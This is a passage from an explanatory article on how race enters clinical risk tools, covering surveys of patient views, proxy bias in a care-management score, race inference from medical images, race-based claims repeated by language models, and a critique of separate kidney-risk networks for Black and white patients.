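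The American survey included only people who use the internet, understand English well and had joined a standing survey panel. The international survey recruited volunteers from the online platform Prolific, with a median age of 32 and an average of 23 people per country. It used quotas to recruit roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, so its totals don't represent the population of any country or of the world. James Diao and Emma Pierson worked on both surveys, so their results aren't fully independent. A cancer calculator is also an easy case because a higher score usually brings more tests, and people might answer differently about a lung test that lowers their disability pay.

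Interviews with patients also support the critics. Schmidt, Shohet and colleagues (2023), in *Patients' Perspectives on Race and the Use of Race-Based Algorithms*, found that most patients they interviewed hadn't known that race affected risk assessments and care. The patients' views on race and discrimination in health care varied, according to Medical Xpress' *Most patients unaware of how race is used to make risk assessments* (2023). The interviews about the childbirth calculator showed a similar lack of openness among some clinicians.

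In the American survey, 8.3% of respondents were uncomfortable with a doctor using race if the doctor discussed how and why, compared with 31.3% if the doctor used it without asking. Only 8.6% could remember ever being told that race had affected a medical recommendation. The trust argument is therefore a good reason to tell patients about a race term, but a much weaker reason to remove one that helps them.

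### Whether a tool without a race field is blind to race

Race can still affect a tool's results after developers remove it from the inputs, because it can also affect the outcome they choose to predict, the other inputs and the text that a model learns from.

The best-known example is the care-management score described earlier, which had no race term but underestimated Black patients' needs because it used health spending to measure illness. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for a programme of extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

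Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that eliminating the difference in illness between Black and White patients at the cut-off score would raise the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so the remedy was to have it predict something closer to illness.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a study of health organisations' views on algorithms, quotes a comment about a similar problem in intensive care. The SOFA score, which rates organ failure, has no race term. But according to the comment, several studies found that it predicts deaths among Black and white patients inaccurately, in a pattern likely to divert resources from Black patients.

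Medical images present a different difficulty because AI models may be able to infer race from them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite studies in which models did so with high accuracy from chest X-rays, although people can see no sign of race in the images. Judy Gichoya and colleagues published the main study in 2022. The evidence is weaker for heart ultrasounds. Also in 2022, Grant Duffy and colleagues found that their models couldn't reliably identify race from ultrasounds, and that the models' apparent accuracy varied with the mix of ages and sexes in the training data.

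A model that can infer race can reproduce the effect of a race term that its developers left out. Suppose two equally large groups have risks of 12% and 6%, and an image model can tell which group a patient belongs to 95% of the time. If nothing else in the image predicts the disease, the model's most accurate estimates will be 11.7% for patients it places in the first group and 6.3% for the others, which is nearly what a race-aware tool would give. If the difference in risk is real, the hidden race term makes the estimates more accurate. If the difference comes from missed diagnoses, the hidden term reproduces that error, and there is no coefficient to remove.

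The studies show that X-rays contain information about race, but they don't show that every diagnostic model uses it. To find out whether a particular model does harm, a hospital has to compare the model's errors in each racial group, using outcomes it trusts more than the original labels.

Language models can also reintroduce race adjustments, because they learn from decades of medical writing. In 2023 Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. All four sometimes repeated race-based medical claims. Some answers recommended using race to estimate kidney function and justified this with claims about Black people's muscle mass. The same model could also answer the same question differently on another attempt. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results don't show how often current ones make such mistakes. Newer models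 may still be inconsistent, though, so a single correct answer in testing wouldn't show that a model is reliable.

In these examples, the problem comes from what the model learned. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) concludes that removing race from a model isn't enough, because historically biased data continue to influence it.

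Adding race doesn't correct such data either. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models with and without race as an input for emergency patients, and warns that including it may lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission. Doctors decide whom to admit, so a race term may partly reflect how they have treated each group. The study suggests that race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness than for making its predictions. A hospital can run that check only if it keeps recording race after removing it from the formula.

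### Separate models for Black and white patients

Some researchers have instead trained a separate model for each race. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues (2025) built neural networks to predict whether a patient's kidney disease would get substantially worse within five years. They compared a network trained on patients of all races, without race as an input, with a pair of networks, one trained only on Black patients and the other only on white patients.

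The single network and the pair of separate networks ranked patients about equally well, with C-statistics of 0.79 and 0.80. The single network underestimated Black patients' average risk by 3.8 percentage points, and the separate networks reduced this error to 0.5 points or less. This improvement is expected, because a model trained only on Black patients will usually match their average risk.

Behmard and colleagues also report that the separate networks gave a high-risk label the same meaning in both groups, with about 64% of labelled patients getting worse. Their own counts don't support this:

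| Separate networks | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Got worse | 840 | 900 |
| Labelled high-risk and got worse | 510 | 294 |
| Labelled high-risk and did not get worse | 365 | 144 |
| Share of high-risk patients who got worse | 58% | 67% |
| Missed cases | 39% | 67% |
| False alarms | 17% | 4% |

With the single network, 67.5% of the Black patients and 58.6% of the white patients labelled high-risk got worse. If the counts are right, the separate networks reversed that gap instead of closing it, and they missed two-thirds of the white patients whose disease progressed. (Some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable, as the impossibility theorem implies for groups with different rates of disease.)

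The data are also a reason for doubt. One source was a cross-sectional national health survey, which examined people at a single point in time, so it can't show whose kidneys got worse over five years. In the bowel cancer study, which followed patients over time, separate models were no fairer than a single model with race as an input.
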